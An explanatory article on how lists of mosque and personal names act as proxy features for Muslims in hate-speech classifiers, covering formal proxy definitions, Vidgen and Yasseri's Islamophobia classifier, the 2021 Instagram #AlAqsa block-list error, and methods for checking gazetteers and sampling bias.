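# Proxy features in hate-speech classifiers: how lists of names and places come to stand for a protected group, and how to test for it

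## What a proxy feature is in hate-speech detection

A hate-speech classifier is software that estimates whether a piece of text, usually a social media post, attacks people for their religion, ethnicity, sex or a similar characteristic. Platforms use it to remove posts, hide them, or choose which ones a human moderator sees. A protected group is a group of people who share a characteristic for which the law bars unequal treatment or requires special justification for it. A proxy feature is something the software measures in the text, such as the number of mosques a post names, that is closely associated with a protected group and also changes the software's output.

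Two invented posts mention an invented mosque. One reads "Friday prayer at Elm Road Mosque is at 1.15 this week, use the side door." The other reads "Someone should burn Elm Road Mosque to the ground." Each post contains one mosque name, so a rule based only on counting mosque names must flag both or neither. Real classifiers combine the count with other measurements, so the practical question is how much the count adds to the result, and for which posts.

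### From text to decision

A feature is a measured property of a text that a classifier uses as input. The classifier turns the features into a score, commonly between 0 and 1, and flags the post if the score reaches a threshold that the operator has chosen. Logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. A toy version with two features might look like this:

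z = −2 + 1.5 × (mosque names) + 1.8 × (violent verbs), and score = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

| Post | Mosque names | Violent verbs | Score | Flagged at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prayer notice | 1 | 0 | 0.38 | No |
| Arson threat | 1 | 1 | 0.79 | Yes |
| "I burned the rice again" | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | No |
| Ramadan timetable for three mosques | 3 | 0 | 0.92 | Yes |

The weight on mosque names is useful here, because without it the arson threat would score no higher than the burned rice example. But it also gives a prayer timetable a higher score than the arson threat. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because any threshold low enough to flag the threat also flags the timetable.

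A training algorithm adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels people gave to example posts. If mosque names appear more often in the posts labelled hateful than in the others, their weight will tend to be positive, even if nobody decided that mosques are suspicious.

The mosque count is a hand-built feature, meaning that someone decided it was worth measuring and wrote the code for it. In *Detecting weak and strong Islamophobic hate speech on social media*, Vidgen and Yasseri (2018) tried 50 such features, including mentions of mosques, and noted that harmless tweets about Muslims often had input features similar to those of hateful ones.

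Word embeddings don't require such a list. An embedding represents a word as a row of numbers, which an algorithm learns from the words that appear around it in a large body of text. Vidgen and Yasseri trained theirs on 140 million tweets. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers, so the name of a mosque can end up close to "Muslim" even if no one has linked the two.

A fine-tuned language model starts as a network already trained on a lot of general text. The developer then trains it further on labelled posts. For example, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a model called RoBERTa on 86,000 tweets in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*. Such a model's features are internal numbers that nobody chose, and the numbers for a word change with the words around it.

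With a prompted language model, the developer sends a general-purpose model the post along with written instructions, often the platform's own hate-speech policy. The model returns a verdict in words, and there may be no score or threshold to adjust. The developer has no list of features to read, but the model may still have learned associations between groups and hostile language from its original training text.

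### Two kinds of error

Any method can flag a post that isn't hateful or miss one that is. Suppose a classifier processes 1,000 posts, of which human readers judge 100 to be hateful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not hateful | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The false positive rate is the share of non-hateful posts that the classifier flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. The false negative rate is the share of hateful posts that it misses, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The share of flags that are mistaken is a separate measure, here 45 of 125, or 36%. Because most posts are not hateful, even a low false positive rate can produce many wrongly flagged posts. Lowering the threshold catches more hateful posts but also flags more harmless ones.

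Reliance on mosque names can cause both false positives and false negatives. The Ramadan timetable is a false positive. "Someone should burn down the place where they pray" is a false negative: it contains a violent verb but no listed name, so the toy classifier gives it only 0.45. The error rate can be 5% overall but much higher on posts about a single group, so fairness audits compare error rates group by group.

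### Association and influence

A feature is a proxy for a protected group if it is closely associated with the group and influences the classifier's output. Tschantz (2022) surveyed the competing definitions in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* and called these two conditions "capacity" and "use", treating both as matters of degree.

Features are often associated with a protected group without influencing a classifier's scores. Suppose the toy classifier also counts the word "Ramadan", but training gives that count a weight of zero. The count would indicate the subject of a post very well, but it would not affect any post's score. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of face photographs. An algorithm could probably predict skin colour from them, but that does not mean every system built on them uses that information to anyone's disadvantage.

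Some researchers, including Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, define a proxy solely by its association with a protected attribute. When screening a dataset before any model exists, there is little else to measure. The experiments in that paper suggest such screening is worthwhile, since proxies combined with label bias (training labels tilted against a group) did far more damage than a shortage of training examples from that group. The experiments used tables of personal data and medical images rather than posts, but the same mechanism can operate in posts. If annotators mark harmless posts about Muslims as hateful, a count of mosque mentions gives the training algorithm a way to reproduce their mistake. Association alone is still too loose a definition because, as Tschantz points out, many variables correlate at least weakly with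 something like race.

A feature that influences a classifier too much but is not associated with a protected group is an ordinary flaw rather than a proxy. For example, a classifier may give too much weight to exclamation marks and wrongly flag many posts by excited football fans. If exclamation marks are equally common in posts by and about every group, these mistakes are not concentrated on any one group.

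Meeting both conditions does not settle whether using a feature is wrong. Tschantz considers a genetic test for the sickle-cell variant, which is associated with race and determines the prediction of whether someone will develop sickle-cell anaemia. He finds it odd to call the test a proxy for race, since it is obviously connected with the disease in its own right. Mosque names in a detector of anti-Muslim hate are partly like this, and someone still has to judge whether using them is justified.

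### Two definitions from 2017

Two papers from the summer of 2017 turned these ideas into formal tests. The tests differ in what counts as a proxy, what is held fixed and where human judgement is used.

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, search within a program for an intermediate computation that is strongly associated with the protected group and whose value can change the final output while the other inputs stay fixed. The computation must predict the group, and the group must predict the computation. They show why both are needed with the example of a bank that lends to applicants from two zip codes, one mostly white and one mostly black. An applicant's zip code predicts race, but the result of the bank's rule is not associated with race. A test that checked only whether the zip code could predict race would still flag the rule.

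Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, start outside the program, from a causal graph, which is a diagram of arrows showing which variables affect which. For them a proxy is any variable downstream of the protected attribute that the analyst chooses to label as one; a person's name is one of their examples. A predictor R is free of proxy discrimination based on P if, for every pair of values p and p′,

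P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

Here "do" means intervening to set the proxy to a value, rather than selecting cases where it already has that value. Whatever depends on the proxy in the graph then changes with it.

Both tests can be applied to a post about Elm Road Mosque that also mentions its imam. In the test of Datta and colleagues, one changes "mosque" to "church", leaves "imam" in place and checks whether the output changes. In the test of Kilbertus and colleagues, one must also change "imam" to "vicar" if the graph has an arrow from the building to the clergy. The two tests can give different results. Tschantz gives the example of a score equal to P + X, where X always equals −P. Changing P alone changes the score, so the first test finds influence. If X changes with P, the two effects cancel, so the second test finds no discrimination. If instead the score uses only X, and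 X is a copy of P, the first test finds no influence from P, but the second finds a problem.

Kilbertus and colleagues use human judgement at the start, to decide which variables count as proxies, whereas Datta and colleagues use it at the end, to decide whether each proxy use that the search has found is acceptable. Datta and colleagues' method requires the program's code, and Kilbertus and colleagues' requires a credible causal graph. For running text, the graph is harder to get, because few people would try to specify the causal relations between the words of a tweet.

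The method of Datta and colleagues has a different problem, which is that a list of rare names can score low on both association and influence. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 posts are about Muslims, that 50 posts name a mosque, and that 45 of those 50 are among the 300. A post that names a mosque is then about Muslims 90% of the time, against 3% for posts in general. But only 15% of the posts about Muslims name a mosque, so the measure of association, normalised mutual information, is only about 0.10 on a scale from 0 (independence) to 1 (a perfect proxy). The measure of influence is the chance that the output changes when the feature takes its value from another, randomly drawn post. If the feature is recorded as yes or no, only about 1% of draws change its value, so its influence cannot exceed about 1%, however much weight the classifier gives it.

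The test in Sharma (2026), *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, is better suited to measuring association. Designed for lending, it uses the single most revealing value of a feature instead of averaging over all values, and it expresses the strength of evidence as a ratio. In the example, 15% of posts about Muslims name a mosque and about 0.05% of other posts do, a ratio of roughly 290. By that standard the mosque count is a very strong proxy. Influence should likewise be measured on the posts where a listed name occurs.

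### Whom the post is about and who wrote it

Most of this theory grew out of decisions about people, and lending is the standard example. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a bank whose system predicts loan defaults from postcodes. The system has no data on skin colour, but postcodes may carry much of the same information. The postcode describes the applicant, who is also the person affected by the decision. A lender has no legitimate need to know an applicant's ethnicity, so the less the features reveal about it, the better.

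In hate speech, the mosque's name indicates the target group, which is the group the post is about, whether or not the author belongs to it. The detector also legitimately needs this information. In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) compare "I hate women" with "I hate oranges". Only the first is hate speech, because of the group it names. They conclude that in a good classifier a group word should have fairly high necessity, meaning that replacing it in a hateful sentence usually changes the verdict, and low sufficiency, meaning its presence in a harmless sentence rarely causes the sentence to be classified as hateful.

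The toy classifier fails on sufficiency, since enough mosque names will flag a post with no hostility in it. Dropping the separate weight on mosque names and putting the 1.5 on the product of the two counts would make a name matter only alongside a violent verb. The arson threat would still score 0.79, and the three-mosque timetable would fall to 0.12. But a news report that a man tried to burn Elm Road Mosque would also score 0.79, even though it only reports the violence.

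A post's author may not belong to the group the post is about, so the classifier's errors can affect people inside and outside that group. Muslims who post about their own mosque lose prayer notices and appeals for donations. Other people lose posts about Muslims too, such as the local paper's report on a planning application or a neighbour's offer to help after a fire. Suppose that 2% of harmless posts by Muslim users name a mosque, against 0.1% of harmless posts by everyone else, and that the classifier wrongly flags 30% of harmless posts that name a mosque and 5% of the rest. Grouped by author, the false positive rates are 5.5% for Muslims and 5.0% for others, a gap an auditor might well dismiss. Grouped by subject, the rates are 30% for posts that name a mosque and 5% for the rest.

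A proxy feature can also stand for the author's group rather than a group the text mentions. Zhou and colleagues separate bias against words that mention minorities from bias against markers of African American English, a variety of English common among Black Americans. These markers can raise the score of a greeting that mentions no group, so the harm falls on Black authors whatever they write about. Comparing scores for texts about different groups would miss this.

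Reclaimed slurs involve both harms, because a word such as "queer" tends to be less offensive from a member of the group than from an outsider. Zhou and colleagues' fine-tuned classifier wrongly flagged about 10% of harmless tweets with plain mentions of a minority and about 86% of harmless tweets with possibly offensive ones, a class that includes reclaimed slurs. The 86% figure matches six in seven, which suggests that it is based on very few harmless tweets. The annotators saw only the text of each tweet, so they often couldn't tell whether the writer belonged to the group.

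### Identity terms and indirect markers

Identity terms, such as "Muslim" and "gay", name a group directly. Researchers have collected them in large lexicons, which are word lists that software matches against text. The lexicon in *TIDE* (Klu and Sethi, 2023) has 15,123 terms for religion, race, nationality, ethnicity, sexual orientation and gender. Even these terms can be ambiguous without context, since "black" may describe a person or a coat.

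Names of people, places and institutions point to a group only indirectly. A list of such names is called a gazetteer, and some entries are much stronger evidence than others. A mention of a mosque by name is nearly always a reference to Islam. A first name common among Muslims is weaker evidence because many people who have it are not religious, and so is the name of a town with a large Muslim population, because other people live there too. Gazetteer features are also easier to overlook in an audit than explicit group terms, since someone who tests a classifier only with sentences containing the word "Muslim" may never trigger them. In the original toy classifier, "I am a Muslim" contains no mosque name and scores 0.12, while the Ramadan timetable scores 0.92.

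## Checking a list before it enters the system

Faults in a gazetteer are easiest to find before a classifier uses it. Two lists are documented well enough to trace from source to effect. Vidgen and Yasseri used the first to count mentions of mosques for their classifier of anti-Muslim tweets. The second was a block list, a lexicon whose entries trigger removal or hiding without any further judgement of the text. In May 2021 it hid Instagram posts about one of Islam's holiest mosques.

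### A mosque count from Wikipedia

Vidgen and Yasseri wanted to study Islamophobia among people who follow British political parties on Twitter, and a label of hateful or not hateful was too coarse. They define Islamophobic hate speech as content expressing "indiscriminate negativity against Islam or Muslims" and grade it as strong or weak. Strong Islamophobia is explicit negativity against all Muslims, such as calling them barbarians. Weak Islamophobia includes milder remarks about all Muslims, such as saying they are "different", and explicit negativity about a subset of Muslims. It also includes sharing a news story about a terrorist attack while stressing that the attacker is Muslim.

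Vidgen (2019) built the classifier for his doctoral thesis, *Tweeting Islamophobia*. He concedes there that such a news report may be justified and even unavoidable, but it still counts as weak Islamophobia because it links Muslims with terrorism, whatever the writer intended. He asks readers not to use his argument to justify censorship. This position is coherent for a research tool, but the preprint also presents the weak/strong distinction as useful to platforms and governments that regulate social media. In an article for The Conversation, the two researchers mention removing hate as one of its uses. A platform that deleted everything labelled weak would delete news reports that Vidgen accepts as legitimate.

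Three annotators labelled 4,000 tweets for training: 1,000 from far-right accounts, 1,000 from followers of the British National Party and Britain First (both far-right groups), 1,000 from followers of the Conservatives and UKIP, and 1,000 from a keyword search of the whole collection. The preprint gives the keywords as "Muslims" and "Islam", but Vidgen lists eleven in the thesis, including "Mosque" and "Mohammed". Someone who read only the preprint would not know that the word "mosque" helped select the tweets on which the researchers then tested whether mentions of mosques were informative.

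A keyword search brings in harmless posts along with hateful ones, but this one could only find posts by far-right accounts and by followers of the parties under study. A mosque's own account could appear only if it followed one of those parties, so prayer notices and funeral announcements were probably scarce. Vidgen worries that the keyword search is biased towards obvious hatred over subtle kinds, but he doesn't discuss how it affects the lists.

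The annotators were PhD students of politics, including Vidgen and a practising Muslim. In his guidelines, Vidgen treats any reference to Islam, or to things closely associated with it such as mosques, as a sign of possible Islamophobia, but notes that a general statement about Muslims can be neutral or positive. Annotators who could not decide whether a tweet was harmless or weakly Islamophobic were to choose weak and flag it for another look. The guidelines also describe the tweets as coming from far-right accounts, although a quarter came from followers of the Conservatives and UKIP. One of their eight examples of strong Islamophobia is a post promoting a rally against a mosque in Loughborough.

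Each of these choices is defensible, but all of them make it somewhat more likely that a doubtful tweet about a mosque gets a hateful label, and an algorithm trained on such labels will give mosque names more weight. The size of the effect is unknown, because the agreement figures don't cover tweets about mosques separately. Overall, all three annotators chose the same label for about 90% of tweets, and the majority decided the rest. This produced 3,106 tweets labelled as not Islamophobic, 484 as weakly Islamophobic and 410 as strongly Islamophobic. The researchers then cut the non-Islamophobic class to 447 tweets, which left a training set of 1,341. About 85% of it came from far-right accounts and followers of the two far-right groups.

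The preprint describes two of the classifier's hand-built features, mentions of Muslim names and of mosques, as new. The thesis has a similar third feature, mentions of Islamist terrorist attacks. Vidgen made the lists for all three from the Wikipedia pages "Arabic name", "List of mosques in the United Kingdom" and "List of Islamist terror attacks", which he consulted on 2 July 2018.

The names list is labelled as Muslim but comes from a page about Arabic names, so it will include people who aren't Muslim and omit many who are. Arab Christians have Arabic names too, and most Muslims are not Arabs. Many British Muslims have family roots in Pakistan or Bangladesh, where plenty of common names come from Persian, Urdu or Bengali. "Mohammed" is also ambiguous, since in a tweet it may mean the prophet, a politician or someone the writer knows.

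The mosque page fits its label better, but it also has gaps and ambiguities. It currently covers notable mosques, so a prayer room in a converted house may well be missing. Some entries are formal names that few people would type in full, such as "Wapping Noorani Masjid & Cultural Centre". "Markazi Masjid" means roughly "central mosque", and mosques elsewhere use the same name. The page abbreviates Greenwich Islamic Centre to GIC, which is also the name of Singapore's sovereign wealth fund.

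The effect of all this depends on what the software matched, which is unclear from the record. Vidgen describes a dictionary "derived from" the page but doesn't print its entries. If it held only full names, it would have missed most casual mentions. If it held single words, "Ramadan Masjid", a mosque in east London, could have put the name of the fasting month on a list of mosques. The thesis also describes the feature first as a yes-or-no input and then as a count. In the toy classifier of the previous section, the Ramadan timetable for three mosques scores 0.92 and is flagged if the software counts names, but scores 0.38 and is not flagged if it records only whether any appear.

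The researchers then searched for the combination of extra features that most improved on word embeddings alone. Vidgen reports the most accurate combination for each number of extra features.

| Features added | Most accurate set |
|---|---|
| 1 | Mosques |
| 2 | Mosques, determiners (words such as "the") |
| 3 | Mosques, web links, words expressing fear |
| 4 | Mosques, web links, total emotional wording, determiners |
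| 5 | Mosques, retweet marker, facilities, organisations, locations |
| 6 | Mosques, web links, retweet marker, conjunctions, locations, organisations |
| 7 | Mosques, web links, exclamation marks, adverbs, conjunctions, determiners, locations |

The set of six features became the final model, which was about two percentage points more accurate than the embeddings alone. Mosque mentions appear in all seven sets, and no other feature appears in more than four. The features for Muslim names and terrorist attacks appear in none of them.

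Vidgen takes the recurrence of the chosen features as evidence that they are real signs of Islamophobia rather than accidents of the data. This is partly convincing for the mosque count. There are nearly 16 million ways to choose six features from 50, so some combinations will fit the 1,341 tweets by chance, but chance is a poor explanation for one feature being chosen at every set size. However, all seven searches used the same tweets, so a feature that works because of how those tweets were collected would also recur.

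His explanation for the mosque count has a gap too. He suggests that people who mention mosques are probably discussing Islamic practices, or possibly terrorist attacks on mosques. That is a reason to expect their posts to be about Muslims, but not to expect hostility towards them. Someone who writes about an attack on a mosque may well be condemning it.

The counts of locations and organisations came from named entity recognition, software that marks the people, places and organisations in a text. It uses a statistical model, so there is no list to read, and checking what it counts requires running it on sample posts and looking at the marks. Its counts may also overlap with the gazetteer's. If the software marks "East London Mosque" as an organisation, a single mention raises two of the six features, and deleting the mosque list would remove only one of them.

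Names can still affect the final model without the names list, because the word embeddings cover any name that was common enough in the tweets they were trained on. The search showed only that the most accurate feature sets did not include a separate yes-or-no feature for names.

Vidgen and Yasseri nevertheless recommended the mosque count to other studies because the search kept selecting it. In the thesis, Vidgen repeats the suggestion but warns against using the classifier in other research without validating it again. The same caution should apply to the feature, because the mosque list suited tweets from far-right circles in 2017 and 2018, and the users of another hate-speech team's platform may mention mosques for quite different reasons.

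### How the name of a mosque reached a block list

The Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem is the third-holiest site in Islam. On 7 May 2021, the last Friday of Ramadan, Israeli police entered it during prayers, and clashes continued over the following days. People posted videos under #AlAqsa and its Arabic equivalents, then found that Instagram had removed their posts or hidden them from search results. BuzzFeed News reported that week that some people received notices citing "violence or dangerous organizations".

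The trouble began with an armed Palestinian group that shares the name, the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades, which the United States and the European Union classify as terrorist. Instagram's owner, Meta, then named Facebook, bans praise and support for such groups, and US law forbids American companies to give them material support. The US Treasury publishes the names of organisations under sanctions.

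Meta later hired a consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), to review its conduct during the crisis because the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, had recommended an independent study. BSR reported in September 2022 that a worker in Meta's outsourced services was taking terms from an updated Treasury list that included the Brigades. The report said the worker added #AlAqsa to a hashtag block list, which removed posts with that hashtag from search results.

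The edit removed "Brigades" from the group's name, leaving only the part it shares with the mosque's name. The problem is wider in Arabic, where *al-aqsa* is also an ordinary adjective meaning "the farthest" or "the maximum". A block list only compares strings of letters, so it could not use the rest of the post to distinguish these meanings. No one with knowledge of the region had to approve the entry before it took effect.

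Employees raised concerns on 11 May, and Meta explained the next day that Al-Aqsa was also the name of an organisation under US sanctions. A member of Meta's policy team on dangerous organisations wrote internally that sharing a name "does not make the place and the organization the same", and that removals based only on the name were errors. Another employee asked colleagues to imagine that a group named "Washington's troublemakers" was designated and a company then removed every post mentioning Washington.

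Ashraf Zeitoon, the company's head of policy for the Middle East and North Africa until 2017, did not believe the explanation. He told BuzzFeed News that the company employed some of the world's leading terrorism experts, and that matching one word of a two-word name was "a lame excuse". He suspected that the company feared upsetting Israeli interests, or that many users had reported the posts. A spokesperson said human error was the cause, not a government request.

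BSR's account partly answers him. The experts he had in mind could have told the mosque from the Brigades, but the system let someone else make the edit without asking them. The account came from people inside Meta, though, and BSR states that its review is not an audit. The account also doesn't explain the removals that BuzzFeed News described, since a hashtag block only hides posts from search. In one case Instagram took down an infographic about the mosque, and an employee who complained learned that the reason was a reference to "alaqsa". This suggests that software or moderators were using the same shortened name in at least one other part of the system. Neither source gives the number of posts affected.

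The hashtag block is easy to confuse with a separate fault from the same week. Around 6 May, many users could not post Instagram stories about Palestine. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, attributed this to a technical bug that affected many countries and had nothing to do with content. Some affected users did not accept that explanation either. A count of complaints from that week would include both problems, though only the hashtag block came from a list.

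BSR found unintentional bias at Meta, meaning rules that look neutral but affect some people more than others. It found no sign that staff had set out to harm any group. Part of the bias came from the source of the list. Governments' terrorist designations fall disproportionately on people and organisations that identify as Muslim, so a company that builds its rules on them will act more often against Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users, both correctly and by mistake. Proofreading can't correct this, because a list can match its source in every entry and still affect one group more than others.

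BSR recommended that Meta's own staff approve any keyword that an outsourced worker wants to block, and that the company introduce quality control for new entries. In *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta's Human Rights Impact* (2022), Meta's human rights director, Miranda Sissons, wrote that the error "never should have happened" and that expert teams now vet and approve these keywords.

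The faulty list was a block list for designated organisations, not part of a hate-speech classifier, so the case is not evidence of how often such classifiers make mistakes. A single bad entry on a block list decides the outcome, whereas in a classifier it adds to a score and other features may outweigh it. But bad entries get onto both kinds of list in the same ways. Suppose someone shortens "Ramadan Masjid" to "Ramadan" and adds it to the mosque names in the toy classifier. The classifier then scores "I burned the rice again, and on the first night of Ramadan" at 0.79 instead of 0.45 and flags it.

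Mistakes in a classifier are also harder to notice. Instagram's users could see that a hashtag page was empty, and employees could trace the reason to one word. The person who wrote the post about the rice would be told at most that it broke a rule on hate speech, with no mention of an entry on a list of mosques.

### What to settle before using a list

Some checks are questions for the right person, such as where the list came from and who may change it. Finding ambiguous and missing entries requires some counting.

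To test an entry for ambiguity, a team can collect recent posts that contain it and ask someone who knows the language and the place what it refers to in each one. Suppose a list includes "Al-Aqsa" as a name for the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades. If 190 of 200 posts containing the word are about the mosque, 6 are about the Brigades and 4 are about something else, the entry is correct for only 3% of them. The team can see that it is unusable without training a classifier.

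With a better entry, the conclusion depends on the size of the sample. If a share p of all posts with the name use it in some other sense, the chance that n randomly chosen posts contain no such use is

(1 − p)^n

Setting this probability to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. A reader who finds no wrong uses in 50 posts can therefore say only that the rate of wrong uses is probably below about 6%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 posts with no wrong uses.

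Few teams can read 300 posts for every name, so they should start with the names that match most often. Suppose a gazetteer has 200 entries, of which 198 are unambiguous and match 10 posts a day each. The other two are also ordinary words and match 2,000 posts a day each. These two are 1% of the list but produce 4,000 of the 5,980 daily matches, or 67%. A reviewer who sorts the list by number of matches will see them first, whereas a random sample of entries will probably miss them.

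A list's matches do not show which entries are missing, so the team has to look for them separately. It can search for posts that contain "mosque" or "masjid", pick out those that name a particular building, and count how many of these name a building on the list. If 120 posts name a mosque and 45 of them name a listed one, coverage is about 38%. This search will miss places that go by another word, such as "Islamic centre", but local Muslim organisations can supply many of those names. If coverage is uneven, the classifier will wrongly flag more posts about listed mosques and miss more threats against unlisted ones.

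The team should also check which groups have a list. A mosque gazetteer at least matches the task of a classifier that detects only anti-Muslim hate. A general hate-speech classifier that has a mosque gazetteer but no similar lists for churches, synagogues and temples would treat posts about Islam differently from posts about other religions.

Names also change in meaning and frequency. A sample from a quiet month in early 2021 would have been little help in predicting how people would use #AlAqsa in the second week of May. So the owner should review the list whenever the source changes or a listed place is in the news, as well as on a fixed date. The Instagram error entered through an update to a source list, so new entries need the same check as the original ones.

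The checklist below has seven items, with the answers that a team might record for an invented list of mosque names.

| Item | Question | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Where did the names come from, when, and what did the team change? | Public web page of UK mosques, copy of 1 December 2026. Full names and common short forms kept, abbreviations dropped. |
| Who is on it | Which people or places does the source favour, and do other groups have a similar list? | 212 mosques, mostly large and in cities. No lists for other religions. |
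| Ambiguous entries | What else do the names refer to, starting with those that match most often? | Top 20 names checked, 50 posts each. "Ramadan" removed. Names that several mosques share kept. |
| Missing entries | What share of real mentions does the list catch? | 45 of 120, or 38%. Small-town mosques mostly absent. Local organisations asked for names. |
| Intended use | What may the list do, and what may it not do? | One input to a detector of anti-Muslim hate. Not for a block list, and not for a general hate-speech classifier. |
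| Owner | Who approves each change, and does that person know the languages and places involved? | Named policy lead, with an Urdu and an Arabic speaker. Contractors may propose entries but not add them. |
| Review date | When does the approval lapse, and what triggers an earlier check? | 1 June 2027. Earlier if the source changes or a listed mosque is in the news. |

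## Predicting how a list will behave outside the training data

Even an accurate, unambiguous and nearly complete list can cause classification errors, because what a classifier learns about a listed name depends on the other posts in the training set, and those posts are rarely typical of what users write. A team can estimate much of this effect with a few counts and Bayes' rule before it runs an audit.

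### The same word in three collections

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a post containing a listed word is hateful:

P(hateful | word) = P(word | hateful) × P(hateful) / P(word)

The arithmetic is easier with odds, the number of hateful posts per harmless one. The odds among posts that contain the word equal the odds in the whole collection times P(word | hateful) / P(word | harmless).

Suppose a listed word appears in 30% of hateful posts and 6% of other posts, a ratio of 5. These percentages are invented, as are the platform in the last two rows below and its 1% rate of hateful posts. The tweet counts in the first two rows are real and come from Vidgen and Yasseri's mosque-count study.

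| Collection | Hateful posts | Word in harmless posts | Posts with the word that are hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set after thinning | 894 of 1,341 (67%) | 6% | 91% |
| All annotated tweets | 894 of 4,000 (22%) | 6% | 59% |
| Platform | 1% | 6% | 5% |
| Platform whose users mention mosques more | 1% | 12% | 2.5% |

The first three rows differ only in the share of hateful posts. The fourth also changes how often people use the word. Ordinary users in that row, many of them Muslim, mention mosques twice as often as the sampled accounts did, so the ratio drops to 2.5. About 39 of every 40 posts containing the word are then harmless.

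Differences in usage can also make the list more predictive. On a general platform, most hateful posts attack other groups and most harmless posts have nothing to do with religion. If a mosque name appeared in 3% of hateful posts and 0.1% of harmless ones, the ratio would be 30. With the same 1% rate of hate, 23% of posts with a mosque name would be hateful. A team therefore needs to measure both the rate of hate and the ratio on the platform where it will use the list.

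The invented 1% is probably too high. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) drew random samples from all the tweets posted on one day in September 2022, and three native speakers labelled each tweet. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, and in English 0.19% were. With a ratio of 5, the English rate implies that about 1% of posts containing the word would be hateful. These rates are only a rough guide for a mosque list, because they cover attacks on every protected group but follow Twitter's policy, which is narrower than Vidgen and Yasseri's category of weak Islamophobia.

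Even phrases that look unmistakably hateful can appear in tweets that aren't. Tonneau and colleagues searched the whole day's 375 million tweets and retweets for nine explicit calls to violence, including "exterminate muslims". They got 90 matches and judged only five to be hateful. Twitter may have removed some hateful matches in the ten minutes before collection, but the result is still a reason not to treat a match as proof that a tweet is hateful.

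### Thinning the harmless class

Vidgen and Yasseri had a sensible reason to discard harmless tweets. A classifier that labeled all 4,000 annotated tweets harmless would be right 78% of the time but detect nothing, so researchers often balance the classes before training.

They discarded tweets at random, which should leave the share of harmless tweets containing any given word about the same. In logistic regression, this leaves the word's weight roughly unchanged and raises only the constant, here by ln(3,106 / 447), or about 1.94. A developer who knows how many tweets were discarded can subtract that amount from the constant afterwards.

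If the toy classifier had been trained on a set thinned this much, the correction would lower the arson threat's score from 0.79 to 0.35 and the score of the timetable for three mosques from 0.92 to 0.64. The correction has the same effect as raising the threshold, so the timetable would still score higher than the threat.

Thinning also wastes examples. At the invented rate of 6%, about 186 of the 3,106 harmless tweets would contain the listed word, but only about 27 of the 447 left after thinning would. The classifier would then have very few innocent mentions to learn from.

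### Keyword searches and hostile accounts

Random sampling requires a lot of annotation when hate is rare. At the English rate, annotators would have to label about 470,000 tweets to find 894 hateful ones. Researchers therefore search for promising keywords or sample from places where they expect hostility, and both methods can change the ratio as well as the rate.

Suppose a team combines tweets from a search for "mosque" with random tweets from the same accounts. The hateful tweets will mostly be about Muslims, while many of the harmless ones will be about football or the weather. A classifier can then separate the two fairly well by detecting the subject, without learning to tell hostility from ordinary talk about Islam.

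Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, showed that the way posts are collected can link ordinary football words to abuse. They examined six collections of posts, none of them a pure random sample. Between 10% and 58% of the posts in these collections were abusive, while the paper cites an estimate of 0.1% to 3% for Twitter as a whole. One widely used collection of 16,165 tweets was built by searching for terms likely to turn up abuse, and it contained many sexist tweets about women as football commentators. "Commentator" and "football" were among the ten words most strongly associated with abuse in that collection.

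The researchers trained a simple classifier on that collection and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, though at most 5% were abusive, so at least 13 of every 14 flags were wrong. The researchers also removed 25 subject words from the original data and retrained the classifier. Its F1 score, which combines the share of abuse found with the share of flags that are correct, fell from 80 to 75, because some of its earlier performance had come from recognizing the subject.

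A single account had written 99% of the racist tweets in the same collection, so a classifier could succeed by learning one person's favourite topics and turns of phrase. In a collection from Facebook pages on contentious topics, common Arabic names such as Nahid were strongly associated with abuse. In another collection, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts.

Hostile sources can have this effect even without a keyword search. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on a random sample of posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. They then estimated each word's influence by masking it and averaging the change in score over different surrounding words. "Mosques" ranked fourth, behind three slurs and well ahead of "muslim". A high rank can be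 accidental, since the top 20 included "nitrous" and "niro", but it also included "islam" and "muhammad".

*Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Razo and Kübler, 2020) partly qualifies the findings of Wiegand and colleagues, whose six collections differed in source as well as sampling method. Razo and Kübler applied both random and topic-based sampling to the same two large collections. Abuse was again harder to detect in the topic-based samples, but the source mattered more. With random sampling, the F1 score for abusive posts was 66 on Wikipedia discussion pages and 34 on news-site comments. With topic-based sampling, the scores were 52 and 29.

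That experiment doesn't test whether subject words cause false positives on new posts, so it doesn't contradict the football result. It does suggest that a team should check whose posts it collected as carefully as it checks the search terms. In the mosque-count study, dropping the keyword sample would still leave 3,000 tweets from far-right accounts and followers of a few political parties.

Testing on held-back posts from the same collection will not expose any of this, because those posts share its peculiarities. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested publicly available classifiers on three kinds of data. Average precision, which summarises the share of flags that are correct across all thresholds, was 87% on HateCheck, a suite of constructed test sentences, 40% on academic collections and 9% on a random sample of tweets. Part of that fall follows from Bayes' rule, since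 precision drops when hate is rarer even if a classifier recognises it equally well. The classifiers also confused merely offensive tweets with hateful ones.

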